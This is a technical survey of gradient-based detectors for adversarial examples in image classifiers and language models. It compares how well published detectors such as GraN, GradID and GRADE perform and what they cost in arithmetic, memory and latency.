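# The computational cost of gradients in adversarial example detection

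## Adversarial examples, detectors and the gradients they read

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately changed slightly so that a machine-learning model gives a wrong or unwanted output. A detector is a procedure that tries to catch such inputs before anyone acts on the model's answer. Many detectors use only the input or what the model already computes when it answers. Others compute gradients, which are lists of derivatives that measure how strongly the model's output depends on each number in the input or in the model itself. Computing gradients requires running the model backward as well as forward on every input, including harmless ones. This extra computation grows with the size of the model, and researchers disagree about whether the information it provides is worth it.

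### Why many tiny changes add up

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, traced the weakness to the way many small input changes add up. A linear classifier multiplies each input number by a weight, adds the products and decides by the size of the sum. If an attacker can change each number by at most ε, the best attack raises numbers with positive weights and lowers those with negative weights by ε, so that every change pushes the sum the same way. With n inputs and weights of average absolute value m, the sum shifts by ε·m·n, which grows with n even though ε stays fixed.

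A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels, with three colour values per pixel, has 3,072 inputs. If each value can change by 8/255, which is eight steps on the usual 255-step brightness scale, and the weights have a mean size of 0.01, changing one value moves the score by about 0.0003. An attacker who knows the sign of each weight can change all the values so that their effects add up, which moves the score by about 0.96. In a logistic classifier, which converts the score into a probability, a shift of that size can reduce confidence in one class from 62% to 38%. Random noise of the same strength does almost nothing because its effects mostly cancel. If every weight has size 0.01, the typical shift from noise is about 0.017.

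For a linear model, the weights supply those signs. For a deep network, Goodfellow and colleagues took them from the input gradient, the derivatives of the network's loss with respect to every element of the input. The loss is a number that measures how badly the output fits a given label. Their fast gradient sign method computes this gradient once, keeps only the signs and changes each element by ε in the direction of its sign. Later attacks repeat the step many times, and undefended networks are very vulnerable to them. Finlay, Calder and colleagues (2018), in *Lipschitz regularized Deep Neural Networks generalize and are adversarially robust*, trained an image classifier that erred on 4% of ordinary test images from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of 32-by-32 photographs in ten classes. With changes of up to 8/255 allowed, it erred on all of them. Changes of less than one brightness step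 raised the error rate to half.

The linear explanation is incomplete for deep networks. Many deep networks are piecewise linear, meaning that they are linear within small regions of input space but change behaviour at the borders. If the linear explanation held exactly, an image and its adversarial version would lie in the same region. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested this and found that they did not, and that the network was more nonlinear along the attack direction than along a random one. The combined effect of many small changes still explains why high-dimensional inputs are so vulnerable to attack, but it does not predict how a deep network behaves between the original image and the adversarial one.

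### Detectors, their errors and their opponents

A detector gives each input a score and flags the input as adversarial when the score passes a threshold. *GraphRectify* (Vashagh and Razavi-Far, 2026) lists scores based on the classifier's confidence, the stability of its answer when the image is smoothed or coarsened, and statistics of its activations, which are the intermediate numbers its layers produce.

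Any threshold will flag some ordinary inputs as adversarial, and the share it flags is the false positive rate. Finlay and colleagues aimed for a rate of 5% when they set the threshold of a gradient-based detector, and it rejected 6% of clean test images. Whether that is tolerable depends on how rare attacks are. Suppose a service handles a million inputs a day, of which 100 are adversarial. A detector that catches every attack at a 5% false positive rate would raise 100 correct alarms and almost 50,000 false ones each day.

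Papers often report the AUC (area under the curve), which does not depend on a threshold. *Detecting Adversarial Samples through Sharpness of Loss Landscape* (Zheng, Dou and colleagues, 2023) explains it as the probability that an adversarial input gets a higher score than an ordinary one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The AUC is useful for comparing detectors, but a detector with a high AUC can still perform poorly at the very low false positive rates that a busy service needs.

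Every such figure also depends on what the attacker is assumed to know. In their survey *Adversarial Example Detection for DNN Models*, Aldahdooh, Hamidouche and colleagues (2021) separate knowledge of the classifier from knowledge of the detector. An attacker with full access to the classifier can compute its gradients and still be unaware that a detector exists. A better-informed attacker knows the type of detector and has to estimate the rest. The best-informed attacker knows the detector's design, training data and output, and can search for an input that both fools the classifier and keeps the detector's score low. Vashagh and Razavi-Far note that attacks designed with the detector in mind, called adaptive attacks, often get past detectors that look reliable against ordinary attacks, so a detection rate measured only against attackers unaware of the detector is closer to an upper limit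 than to an estimate.

### Forward and backward through a small network

A forward pass is one run of the network from input to output. A small example network has two inputs, two hidden units and two classes, A and B. The first hidden unit computes x₁ + 2x₂, the second computes −x₁ + x₂, and both replace negative results with zero. The output layer uses the first unit's value as the score for A and the second's as the score for B. For the input (1, 0.5), the hidden units produce 2 and 0. Converting these scores into probabilities in the usual way (exponentiate, then divide by the total) gives 88% for A and 12% for B.

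The backward pass applies the chain rule one layer at a time, from the output back to the inputs. It needs a label to start from. With label A, the target output is (1, 0), and subtracting it from the actual probabilities gives (−0.12, 0.12), the derivative of the loss with respect to the two class scores. Multiplying this by the output weights gives the gradient at the hidden units. The second unit was cut off at zero, so no gradient passes through it. The first has a gradient of −0.12, and multiplying that by its input weights of 1 and 2 gives an input gradient of (−0.12, −0.24). Lowering either input would raise the loss, and the second input has twice the effect.

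The same backward pass also computes the parameter gradient, the derivatives of the loss with respect to the network's weights. Each derivative is the backward signal arriving at a weight multiplied by the activation that entered that weight in the forward pass. For the weight from the first hidden unit to A, the derivative is −0.12 × 2 = −0.24. Because the backward pass needs the activations for these products, they have to stay in memory until it has used them.

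| Quantity | Label A (the prediction) | Label B |
|---|---|---|
| Loss | 0.13 | 2.13 |
| Probabilities minus label | (−0.12, 0.12) | (0.88, −0.88) |
| Gradient for the weight from the first hidden unit to A | −0.24 | 1.76 |
| Input gradient | (−0.12, −0.24) | (0.88, 1.76) |

Papers use "gradient-based detector" for methods that read the input gradient and for methods that read the parameter gradient, though the two differ in cost. The input gradient of a CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 entries whatever the size of the network, but computing it requires a backward pass through the whole network. The parameter gradient has one entry per weight, which can mean millions or billions, but a designer can stop the backward pass early and use only the last layer's entries. *GradID* (Razmjoo, Sharifian and Bagheri Shouraki, 2025) does this to save time and memory. *GraN* (Lust and Condurache, 2020) goes through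 all the layers and reduces each layer's parameter gradient to a single number, its size. The "gradient energy" in *A Mimetic Detector for Adversarial Image Perturbations* (2026) is an unrelated quantity from image processing that measures differences between neighbouring pixels and involves no derivative of any network's loss.

### Choosing a label without knowing the answer

The two columns of the table describe the same network and input with different labels, and the gradient under label B is more than seven times as long. A detector that measures gradient length therefore depends heavily on which label it uses. It cannot use the true label, which is known during training but not when the detector is in use.

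The usual substitute is the label the network predicts, which Zheng and colleagues use, as do Lust and Condurache. It requires no extra computation, but the arithmetic above implies that as the network's confidence in its prediction approaches 100%, the difference between probabilities and label approaches zero, and every gradient shrinks with it. An adversarial example that fools the network with great confidence can therefore look normal by this measure. Lust and Condurache counter this by taking the label from the original input and the probabilities from a slightly blurred copy. If the blur removes the attacker's changes, the probabilities no longer match the label and the gradient grows. They found that blurring improves detection but is not essential.

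A designer could also compute every loss against one ordinary class chosen in advance, but inputs from that class would then tend to have small gradients and all others large ones, so the score would mostly reflect what the picture shows. Lee, Prabhushankar and AlRegib (2022), in *Gradient-Based Adversarial and Out-of-Distribution Detection*, avoid favouring any class by giving every input the same label, which never occurs in training and assigns the input to all classes at once. They reason that the network would need larger changes to its weights to fit this label on an unfamiliar input than on a familiar one, and the parameter gradient measures the size of those changes. Finlay and colleagues use no label and differentiate the network's outputs instead of its loss.

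It is less clear which label GradID uses. Razmjoo and colleagues define their loss with the true label, and their procedure for single inputs takes a label as given alongside the image. If that is the true label, the test is easier than real use. By definition, the network puts little probability on the right class for a successful adversarial example, so the gradient would stand out for that reason alone, as in the right-hand column of the table. The paper's high detection rates (above 92% on CIFAR-10) may therefore overstate how well GradID would work in real use.

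### Why steepness should give an attack away

Most gradient detectors rely on the idea that the loss tends to change more steeply around adversarial inputs than around ordinary ones. Zheng and colleagues examined this in BERT, a language model they had trained to sort news articles by topic. They moved the numerical representation of a text in two directions and plotted the loss. The surface was a wide, shallow basin around ordinary texts and a narrow pit with steep walls around adversarial ones, where small further changes easily flipped the prediction.

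They give two reasons. The first is that training lowers the loss on ordinary examples, which leaves them fairly far from the decision boundary, but doesn't do this for adversarial examples. The second is that attackers want the change to go unnoticed, so an attack typically stops as soon as the prediction flips, just across the boundary. In the small network above, an input near the boundary would have probabilities close to 50% each. The backward pass would then start from a difference of about 0.5 instead of 0.12, and both kinds of gradient would tend to be larger.

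Finlay and colleagues reach a similar conclusion from a formula. For a small step of size ε in the worst direction, the loss rises from ℓ(x) to roughly ℓ(x) + ε‖∇ℓ(x)‖, where ‖∇ℓ(x)‖ is the size of the input gradient. Images with large gradients are therefore easy to attack. The formula does not establish that an attacked image also ends up with a large gradient, so they proposed this as a hypothesis and tested it.

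"Steep" can refer here to two measurements that require different amounts of computation. The first is the size of the gradient at the input, which takes a single backward pass. The second is how far the loss can climb near the input, which Zheng and colleagues estimate by repeatedly stepping uphill, computing a new gradient at each step. The second can detect steepness that the first misses, because the gradient is zero at the bottom of a narrow pit.

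Both depend on attacker behavior that the attacker can change. An attacker who pushes an example well past the decision boundary reaches a region where the gradient is smaller, and Finlay and colleagues limit their hypothesis to attacks that don't penalize large gradients. A large gradient is a good clue to careless attacks, but experiments are needed to determine how useful it is for detecting careful ones.

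### A unit of cost, and four responses to it

Detectors' computation is easiest to compare in multiples of F, the arithmetic in one forward pass of the protected network. A classifier with no detector uses F per input. Adding a detector that also classifies a smoothed copy of the input raises the total to about 2F, while one that only reads the classifier's confidence adds almost nothing. A backward pass goes through the same layers in reverse and takes on the order of F. A detector that uses gradient ascent on the loss needs a forward and a backward pass at every step.

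Designers have responded to the computation that gradients require in four ways. Some compute exact gradients for every input because they think no signal that takes less computation is as good. Some approximate the gradient, for instance from the change in output between two forward passes at neighbouring inputs. Some use no gradients and score the activations or outputs that forward passes already produce. Others try to hide the gradients from the attacker, who also relies on them. If a defence only makes the gradients useless to the attacker and leaves the adversarial examples in place, researchers call it gradient masking.

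## What an exact gradient costs in arithmetic, memory and time

The simplest way to compute an input gradient is finite differences. It estimates each entry of the gradient by changing one input number slightly, running the network again, and dividing the change in the output by the change in the input. Including one pass on the original image, this takes n + 1 forward passes for n inputs. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels contains 150,528 numbers, so its gradient would take 150,529 passes, or about two and a half minutes at one millisecond per pass. The result would also be slightly wrong, because a large change introduces error from the function's curvature and a very small one introduces rounding error.

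### Why the whole gradient costs little more than the output

The backward pass computes the same 150,528 numbers, up to rounding, in a small multiple of F. *How to Look Inside the Black Box* (Gasnikov, Gornov and colleagues, 2026) calls this the cheap gradient principle and notes that until the 1980s almost everyone assumed a gradient took n times as much computation as the function. The principle applies to any function that a program computes from elementary operations, provided each operation has few arguments and derivatives that are easy to compute. The backward pass visits each link between two operations once and does a fixed amount of work there, so the total work depends on the length of the program, and the number of inputs matters only through that length.

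Gasnikov and colleagues use an example from the early literature, the product of 1,000 numbers, that shows how much arithmetic the backward pass saves. Computing the product takes 999 multiplications. The derivative with respect to any one number is the product of the other 999, which takes 998 multiplications, so computing all 1,000 derivatives separately takes 998,000. The backward pass instead starts from the final product and works back through the multiplications one at a time. Each step uses the running product from the forward pass and the derivative passed back from the previous backward step, and needs at most two new multiplications. The whole gradient takes 1,996 multiplications on top of the original 999, so computing the function and gradient together takes about three times as many multiplications as computing the function alone.

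Blondel and Roulet (2024), in *The Elements of Differentiable Programming*, state Baur and Strassen's theorem for polynomials, which is that a circuit at most five times as large as the smallest circuit of additions and multiplications for a polynomial can compute its gradient. Gasnikov and colleagues give Baur and Strassen's own constant as 3. The two figures do not conflict, because the 3 counts only multiplications and divisions in which neither number is a constant.

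Real programs also take time to move data and keep records. In *Gradients without Backpropagation*, Baydin, Pearlmutter and colleagues (2022) cite a typical range of 5 to 10 times the function's running time for reverse-mode differentiation, the general name for this method, and warn that it varies greatly between programs. The ratio is usually lower for neural networks, because most of their arithmetic is in a few large matrix multiplications, for which record-keeping is a small part of the work.

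### Counting operations in one layer

A typical layer multiplies its input x by a matrix of weights W to produce y = Wx. If the layer has D inputs and M outputs, W has M × D weights. The forward pass multiplies each weight by an input and adds up the products, which takes about 2MD operations.

During the backward pass, the layer receives a signal u that contains the derivative of the loss with respect to each of its outputs. Blondel and Roulet show that both kinds of gradient follow from u by one multiplication each:

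- The gradient with respect to the layer's input is Wᵀu. It uses every weight once more and takes another 2MD operations or so.
- The gradient with respect to the layer's weights is uxᵀ, a table with one entry per weight. For a single input vector this takes MD multiplications. When the layer processes many positions, such as the words of a text, it also has to add up their contributions, which brings the cost to about 2MD per position.

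In the small example network from earlier, the first rule produced the input gradient (−0.12, −0.24). The second rule multiplies the same signal, −0.12, by the inputs 1 and 0.5, which gives a gradient of (−0.12, −0.06) for the first hidden unit's weights.

Summed over all layers, the arithmetic needed to classify an input is F. Computing the input gradient as well brings the total to about 2F, and computing every parameter gradient too brings it to about 3F. A designer who wants only the input gradient has to set the software to treat the weights as fixed, or it may also compute the parameter gradients and discard them.

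Engineers often say that a backward pass takes twice as much computation as a forward pass. That figure comes from training, which needs the parameter gradients. Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in computing for AI, derived a backward-to-forward ratio of 2:1 for most layers and 1:1 for the first, because training doesn't need the gradient with respect to the data. It then counted operations with a profiler, which records what a chip does. A network with nearly all its weights in the first layer approached 1:1 on large batches of inputs. A network with a single input and larger later layers reached 3:1 on small batches and approached 2:1 on large ones. The excess over 2:1 came from updating the weights, which a detector never does.

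In a companion study, Hobbhahn measured 13 standard image classifiers and found most of them near 2:1. The profiler counted one operation 16 times in one network and missed others, and Hobbhahn attributes the ratios far from 2:1 to such errors. The layer-by-layer derivation is therefore better evidence than the measurements, which mainly confirm that the derivation omits nothing large.

### The bill for a seven-billion-parameter model

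A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token it uses every weight about once, with one multiplication and one addition. A model with 7 billion parameters reading 1,000 tokens therefore has

F ≈ 2 × 7,000,000,000 × 1,000 = 1.4 × 10¹³ operations.

This leaves out the comparisons between tokens, which add a few per cent at this length. On hardware that sustains 10¹⁴ operations per second, the forward pass takes 0.14 seconds. Computing the input gradient (for text, the gradient with respect to the numbers that represent each token) raises the total to 0.28 seconds, and computing the parameter gradients as well raises it to 0.42 seconds. A model ten times as large takes ten times as long in each case, so the ratios stay the same.

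The total computation still grows with the size of the model. If a service handles a million such texts a day, input gradients add 1.4 × 10¹⁹ operations, enough to keep about 1.6 of these chips busy around the clock. With a 700-billion-parameter model, the same detector would occupy about 160 chips. The operator pays for them whether or not anyone attacks the service.

A network's layers must run in sequence, so extra chips can speed up the multiplication within a layer but cannot run the layers at the same time. The backward pass cannot start until the forward pass has produced an output, and it then works back through the layers one at a time. A network with 100 layers therefore takes 100 sequential steps to produce an output and about 200 to produce both an output and a gradient. A detector that classifies a smoothed copy of the input also requires 2F, but it can process the original and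 the copy in parallel. With spare hardware, that detector adds almost no waiting time, while a gradient detector with the same amount of arithmetic roughly doubles it.

Chips work efficiently when they process many inputs together, but training software normally adds up the parameter gradients of the whole batch, and a detector needs a separate gradient for each input. For the 7-billion-parameter model, storing one full gradient at two bytes per entry takes 14 gigabytes, as much as the weights themselves. A detector that needs only the size of each layer's gradient, as GraN does, can measure one layer's gradient and discard it before moving to the next. For a fully connected layer with a single input vector, it does not have to build the gradient uxᵀ at all, because the size of uxᵀ is the size of u times the size of x.

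### Why memory grows with depth, and what checkpointing does about it

A forward pass alone needs little working memory because the software can overwrite a layer's input once it has computed the layer's output. A backward pass uses the activations from every layer in reverse order, so the software must keep those from the first layer in memory the longest. Blondel and Roulet show that for a simple chain of layers, memory for a forward pass depends on the widest layer, while memory for a forward and backward pass grows in proportion to the number of layers.

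For transformers, the architecture behind most language models, Korthikanti, Casper and colleagues (2022), in *Reducing Activation Recomputation in Large Transformer Models*, give a formula for the activations that one layer stores during training at 16-bit precision:

bytes per layer = s × b × h × (34 + 5 × a × s / h).

Here s is the number of tokens, b the number of texts in the batch, h the number of values that represent each token, and a the number of attention heads, the parallel units that compare tokens with one another. A typical 7-billion-parameter model has 32 layers, 32 heads and h = 4,096. For one text of 1,000 tokens, the formula gives about 0.3 gigabytes per layer and 9.6 gigabytes in total, on top of 14 gigabytes of weights. For 4,000 tokens, it gives about 100 gigabytes in total, because the second term grows with the square of the text's length. Modern attention software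 recomputes the comparisons between tokens when needed instead of storing them. This removes the second term, leaving about 4.5 gigabytes for the shorter text and 18 for the longer one.

A detector that uses only the input gradient can store less than this. For a layer that only multiplies its input x by fixed weights, the rule Wᵀu does not involve x, so the software need not store x. It must still store the inputs to the nonlinear steps and to the products between tokens. Omitting everything else, including records needed only for training, cuts the 9.6 gigabytes to roughly 4.4.

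Checkpointing saves much more memory but requires extra arithmetic. The software stores only some intermediate results, called checkpoints, and recomputes the others from the nearest checkpoint when the backward pass reaches them. Blondel and Roulet give formulas for storing everything, for storing only the network's input, and for a scheme that repeatedly halves the network. The table gives their values for a chain of 64 equal layers, along with those for a simpler scheme that stores every eighth result.

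| What the software stores | Layer evaluations before and during the backward pass | Most results in memory at once |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 63 | 64 |
| Every eighth result | 112 | 15 |
| Checkpoints from repeated halving | 192 | 6 |
| Only the network's input | 2,016 | 1 |

Keeping every eighth result cuts memory by about three quarters and adds 49 layer evaluations, a little less than one forward pass. The reduction is larger for transformers because each layer produces many intermediate results from a single input. In the 7-billion-parameter example, storing only the input of each layer takes about 0.26 gigabytes for the checkpoints and 0.3 for the layer being rebuilt. Memory falls from 9.6 gigabytes to about 0.6, but the computation needs one more forward pass. An input gradient then takes about 3F instead of 2F, and a full set of parameter gradients about 4F instead of 3F.

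Networks whose layers are all invertible avoid the trade-off, because the software can recover each layer's input from its output during the backward pass and store almost nothing. Most networks are not built this way, and someone who wants to protect an existing model usually cannot redesign it.

Language-model servers use spare memory to hold the partial results of many conversations at once. On a busy service, a detector that takes even a few gigabytes of that memory for activations can reduce the number of users a chip serves, and a count of operations does not include this loss.

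### Systems with no backward pass

The estimates so far assume that the deployed system can run backward. Many cannot, for reasons that have little to do with arithmetic.

Software for running trained models doesn't need gradients, so it overwrites activations as soon as possible and keeps no record of the operations. It also often merges several operations into one fast routine. Blondel and Roulet explain that a system needs a backward rule for each basic operation to differentiate a program. If the developers of a merged routine supplied only the forward calculation, the system can't compute gradients through that routine.

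An operator can get around this by keeping a second copy of the model in training software. For the 7-billion-parameter model, the second copy's weights take another 14 gigabytes. The second copy must also repeat the forward pass, because the first copy has already discarded its activations, and this raises the total arithmetic for an input gradient from 2F to 3F. The second copy may also round numbers differently from the copy that users rely on.

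Engineers often convert a trained network's numbers to 8-bit or 4-bit values to save memory and time. Rounding the activations turns a smooth function into a step function, whose exact derivative is zero almost everywhere. For example, if a network rounds activations to the nearest 0.1, then 0.52 and 0.54 both become 0.5, and a small change in the input usually does not change the output. Software can treat rounding as having a slope of 1, but then it computes the gradient of a smoother function than the one in use. Rounding only the stored weights causes less trouble because the network remains a smooth function of its input. Software can then compute the gradient if it has a backward rule for the compressed format.

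Chips in phones, cameras and cars often run a network compiled into a fixed sequence of forward operations. The compiler plans the memory in advance and reuses the same small buffers across layers. A backward pass would need additional operations and more memory for activations than the plan provides. Engineers could in principle compile the backward pass too, since it consists mostly of matrix multiplications, but the chip and its tools would have to support every step.

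A company that rents a model through an online interface can send inputs and read outputs, but it cannot see the operations in between. Gasnikov and colleagues point out that the cheap gradient principle fails in such cases because there is no record of the computation to run backward. The company can still approximate the gradient with finite differences, which take n + 1 requests per gradient. The company that runs the model can record the computation, so whether an exact gradient is available depends partly on who operates the detector.

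### Detectors that need more than one gradient

The figures of 2F and 3F are for a single gradient. Some detectors need many, and their costs multiply.

A detector that increases the loss over K gradient steps needs about 2F of arithmetic per step, or 2KF in total. Ten steps need 20F and fifty need 100F. Each step starts from the result of the last, so the steps must run in sequence and the running time also grows with K.

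A detector might also use the gradient of each class score with respect to the input. One backward pass gives the gradient of one number, so C classes need C backward passes. These can all use the stored activations from one forward pass, so the total for input gradients is about (1 + C) × F, which is 11F for the ten classes of CIFAR-10 and 1,001F for a classifier with a thousand classes. The backward passes are independent and can run in parallel with enough hardware. Most gradient detectors instead differentiate a single loss, which combines all the class scores into one number, because this requires only one backward pass.

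Second derivatives measure how the gradient changes from place to place. A detector might use them to find out whether the loss curves sharply around an input. Blondel and Roulet show that computing them along one chosen direction takes a constant multiple of F. A gradient takes about 2F, and differentiating a computation along one direction roughly doubles the work, so the total is around 4F. The full table of second derivatives needs about n such calculations. For a 224-by-224 colour image, it has 22.7 billion entries, which take up 91 gigabytes at four bytes each.

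| Quantity | Approximate total, including classification | What makes it grow |
|---|---|---|
| Input gradient of one loss | 2F | Nothing beyond F |
| All parameter gradients of one loss | 3F | Nothing beyond F |
| Input gradient with checkpointing | 3F | Nothing beyond F |
| Second derivatives along one direction | 4F | Number of directions |
| Search with K gradient steps | 2K × F | Number of steps |
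| Input gradients of C class scores | (1 + C) × F | Number of classes |
| Input gradient by finite differences | (n + 1) × F | Number of inputs |

These multipliers affect the amount of computation more than the choice between input and parameter gradients does. Two papers can both describe a "gradient-based" detector even though one detector uses 2F of computation and the other uses 100F.

### Two measurements on language models

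Two papers from 2026 report the computing resources that gradients require on current language models. They study how to predict whether a model will answer a question correctly and don't test adversarial examples, so they don't show how well gradients reveal an attack.

In *Grad Detect*, Kamat, Blake and Werness (2026) look for hallucinations, which are false statements that a model presents as fact. They attach a fixed reply such as "Sure" to a question, compute the loss of that reply, and compare its gradient for one weight matrix in each layer with averages from earlier questions. On a model with 3 billion parameters and one Nvidia A100 chip, the forward pass took 45 milliseconds and the backward pass took 38 milliseconds. Comparing the gradients and classifying the result took another 9 milliseconds, for a total of 92 milliseconds, or 2.04 times the forward pass. Stopping the backward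 pass after the last five layers reduced the total to 68 milliseconds.

The backward pass was slightly faster than the forward pass, although by operation count it should have been somewhat slower. The questions were short, and on short inputs a chip spends much of its time fetching weights and starting operations, so the operation count does not reliably predict the exact time. Two other details suggest that 92 milliseconds understates the time needed in practice. The fixed reply is not the model's real answer, so a service would probably need this forward pass in addition to those that write the answer. Kamat and colleagues also report that processing 1,000 samples on a model of this size took two to four hours, or 7 to 14 seconds per sample. They do not break that figure down, and preparing the data involves two gradients per question and possibly other work, but the gap is large enough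 to justify timing the whole process before using the method.

In *GRADE*, Wang, Liang and colleagues (2026) use gradients to judge whether a model has the knowledge a question requires. For long answers, they split the text into reasoning steps and run one backward pass per step. They measured the extra time and memory for three models on grade-school mathematics problems.

| Model | Extra time per step | Extra memory |
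|---|---|---|
| Llama, 8 billion parameters | 0.063 s (2.2%) | 2.9 GB (17.1%) |
| Qwen, 7 billion parameters | 0.049 s (1.9%) | 3.3 GB (20.9%) |
| Gemma, 9 billion parameters | 0.116 s (2.6%) | 2.5 GB (12.7%) |

The backward passes in the two papers took similar amounts of time, 38 milliseconds for Grad Detect's 3-billion-parameter model and 63 for Wang and colleagues' 8-billion-parameter one. The reported increases, 104% and 2.2%, differ so much because the papers measure them against different baselines. If 63 milliseconds is 2.2%, Wang and colleagues' baseline is about 2.9 seconds. They call it a forward pass, but a single pass over a short text would not take nearly that long, so the baseline most likely includes generating the reasoning step.

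Generating text is slow because a model must run once for each token, and each run fetches all the weights from memory. A backward pass over the finished step processes all its tokens together, so it makes far better use of each fetch. Grad Detect's extra 47 milliseconds would also look small against a baseline of 2.9 seconds, adding 1.6%.

The backward pass adds a larger percentage to memory than to time because writing a long answer takes much more time than reading a short question but uses the same weights. A 17.1% increase of 2.9 gigabytes implies a baseline of 16.7 gigabytes, of which 8 billion weights at two bytes each take up 16. The time figures may omit the matrix calculations that GRADE performs on the gradients afterwards, since Wang and colleagues attribute the figures to the backward pass.

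How much a gradient adds, relative to the existing computation, depends on what the protected model does. An image classifier answers with one forward pass, so an input gradient roughly doubles the arithmetic, much as in Grad Detect. For a chatbot that writes for several seconds, checking the user's message can take only a few per cent of the total time. But if the check has to finish before the chatbot starts to answer, it delays the first word by its full duration.

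### In what sense gradients are expensive

Computing one input gradient brings the total arithmetic to about 2F, where F is the arithmetic of one forward pass. This multiple does not grow with the network: it is about the same for a small image classifier and a language model with hundreds of billions of parameters. An operator with enough compute to run the model twice can usually handle the arithmetic.

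Gradients are demanding to compute when a detector needs dozens of them per input, or when the system has no spare memory and no working backward pass. Checkpointing can solve the memory problem by adding about one forward pass (F) of computation, but a missing backward pass requires different software, a second copy of the model or a different chip. For a detector that uses a single gradient, these engineering demands are often a better reason to look for an alternative than the number of operations.

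## The case for computing exact gradients

An adversarial example works because the network's answer depends too strongly on small details of the input. On a system that can run a backward pass, a detector can measure that dependence directly by computing the exact gradient. Detectors without gradients have to infer it, for example by adding random noise and seeing whether the answer changes, but each noisy copy tests only one direction. One backward pass gives the slope along all 150,528 input values of a 224-by-224 colour image.

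Avoiding gradients does not always save computation. Many gradient-free detectors compare an input's activations with those of stored training examples at every layer, which can take longer than a backward pass and needs memory for the examples. Lust and Condurache designed GraN with self-driving cars in mind, where time and memory are limited.

### GraN: one number per layer

GraN, short for gradient norm, checks an input in five steps:

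1. Run the network on the input and note the label it predicts.
2. Blur the input slightly and run the network on the blurred copy.
3. Compute the loss of the blurred copy's output against the label from step 1.
4. Run backward from that loss to get the gradient for every weight.
5. Add up the absolute values of the gradients in each layer, and pass these sums to a logistic regression. It multiplies each sum by a learned weight, adds the results and converts the total into a probability that the label is wrong.

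Suppose the small example network from earlier gives the blurred copy of an input, (1, 0.5), an 88% probability of being A. If the network also labelled the original A, the loss is small, and the absolute gradients add up to 0.18 in the first layer and 0.48 in the second. If an attacker pushed the original into class B and the blur undid the attack, step 3 compares the same output with label B, and the sums are 1.32 and 3.52, more than seven times as large.

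Classifying the original takes F, which the service needs to do anyway. The forward pass on the blurred copy takes another F and the backward pass for all parameter gradients takes 2F, so GraN adds about 3F and brings the total to 4F. The remaining steps take almost no compute. With spare hardware, the two forward passes can run in parallel, so the added delay is roughly the time of the backward pass alone.

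Lust and Condurache compared GraN with LID (local intrinsic dimensionality), which they considered the leading detector with the fewest parameters. At each layer, LID compares an input's activations with those of 100 training images and measures the distances to the nearest ones. The table gives the AUC of both detectors on CIFAR-10 and on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits.

| Cause of the wrong label | CIFAR-10: GraN | CIFAR-10: LID | MNIST: GraN | MNIST: LID |
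|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast gradient sign method | 0.988 | 0.992 | 0.995 | 1.000 |
| Repeated gradient steps, variant a | 0.847 | 0.822 | 0.985 | 0.997 |
| Repeated gradient steps, variant b | 0.997 | 1.000 | 0.992 | 1.000 |
| Attack on a few chosen pixels | 0.994 | 0.988 | 0.958 | 0.993 |
| Carlini–Wagner attack (smallest change) | 0.999 | 0.992 | 0.920 | 0.999 |
| Ordinary mistakes | 0.893 | 0.873 | 0.933 | 0.974 |
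| Random noise | 0.892 | 0.817 | 0.940 | 0.963 |

GraN did better than LID in five of seven tests on CIFAR-10 and five of seven on photographs of house numbers, but worse in all seven on MNIST. Lust and Condurache suggest that a network recognises digits from a few features, which an attack can change together. Photographs contain more features, and those the attack doesn't change contradict the false label and enlarge the gradient.

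These scores come from favourable conditions. Lust and Condurache trained the logistic regression separately for each attack, on examples of the attack it was then tested on, and none of the attacks was designed to evade the detector.

GraN's advantage in storage is much clearer. For the CIFAR-10 network, it needs 35 parameters, all in the logistic regression, while LID needs 307,266, nearly all of them pixels of the 100 stored images. GraN also took 0.5% of LID's running time, but this version of LID recomputed the activations of the stored images. Saving those activations would make LID faster but use more memory, and Lust and Condurache put GraN's time at less than half of LID's in that case.

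Even that advantage disappears on some deeper networks. *Efficient detection of adversarial, out-of-distribution and other misclassified samples* (Lust and Condurache, 2021) timed GraN, LID and a detector based on Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far activations lie from the typical values of each class. On a 30-layer network, GraN added 0.01 seconds and the other two added 0.02 each. On a 100-layer network, GraN added 0.04 seconds, LID 0.02 and the Mahalanobis detector 0.07. The backward pass accounted for most of GraN's time, and it takes longer on deeper networks because it goes through the layers in sequence. Averaged over four attacks, three datasets and both networks, the AUC was 0.941 for GraN, 0.938 for the Mahalanobis detector and 0.897 for LID.

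The same experiments offer some evidence that the backward pass adds information. Lust and Condurache built a baseline that blurs the input and measures only the change in the predicted class's probability, without computing a gradient. On naturally misclassified images and images with sensor noise, its average AUC was 0.761, compared with 0.892 for GraN. They did not report this baseline for adversarial examples, the most relevant case here. GraN also had between 100 and 300 trained parameters, compared with the baseline's two, which may explain part of the gap.

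### Detectors that read the input gradient

GraN needs the gradient for every weight. A detector that reads only the input gradient saves about F, and the size of that gradient is the quantity in Finlay and colleagues' hypothesis about attacked images. Li, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Detecting and Recovering Adversarial Examples*, derived a reason for it to be large near a decision boundary. For two classes, their formula reduces to

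‖∇ℓ(x)‖ = 1 / (1 + eᵐ) × ‖∇m(x)‖,

where m is the margin, the predicted class's score minus the other class's score. As in the small example network, the first factor falls from 0.5 at the boundary, where m is 0, to 0.12 at a margin of 2. At a margin of 10 it is 0.000045, about 11,000 times smaller than at the boundary, which is why attacks that stop just across it stand out.

The first factor is the probability that the network gives to the other class, which a forward pass provides. Only the second factor, the steepness of the margin, requires a backward pass. The derivation explains why gradients reveal such attacks, but much of the effect it describes is therefore also visible in the network's confidence.

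Li and colleagues take the gradient's absolute value at every pixel, rather than only its overall size, and train a second network to recognise attacked images from the resulting map. A third network detects attacks from the image itself, and the detector uses the output of whichever of these two networks is more confident.

They tested each part on equal numbers of ordinary and adversarial images, so guessing would be right half the time. On CIFAR-10 and a 20-class subset of ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, the gradient network was right 94–99% of the time against three attacks that look for the smallest change. Against projected gradient descent (PGD), which takes repeated gradient steps and only caps the change to each pixel, the gradient network was right 50–55% of the time. The image network was right almost 100% of the time against PGD and about 50% of the time against the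 other three attacks.

PGD tends to change an image as much as it is allowed to and push it well past the boundary, where gradients are as small as they are for ordinary images. These pixel changes are large enough for the image network to detect. The combined detector was right at least 94% of the time, but it relies on the gradient for only some attacks.

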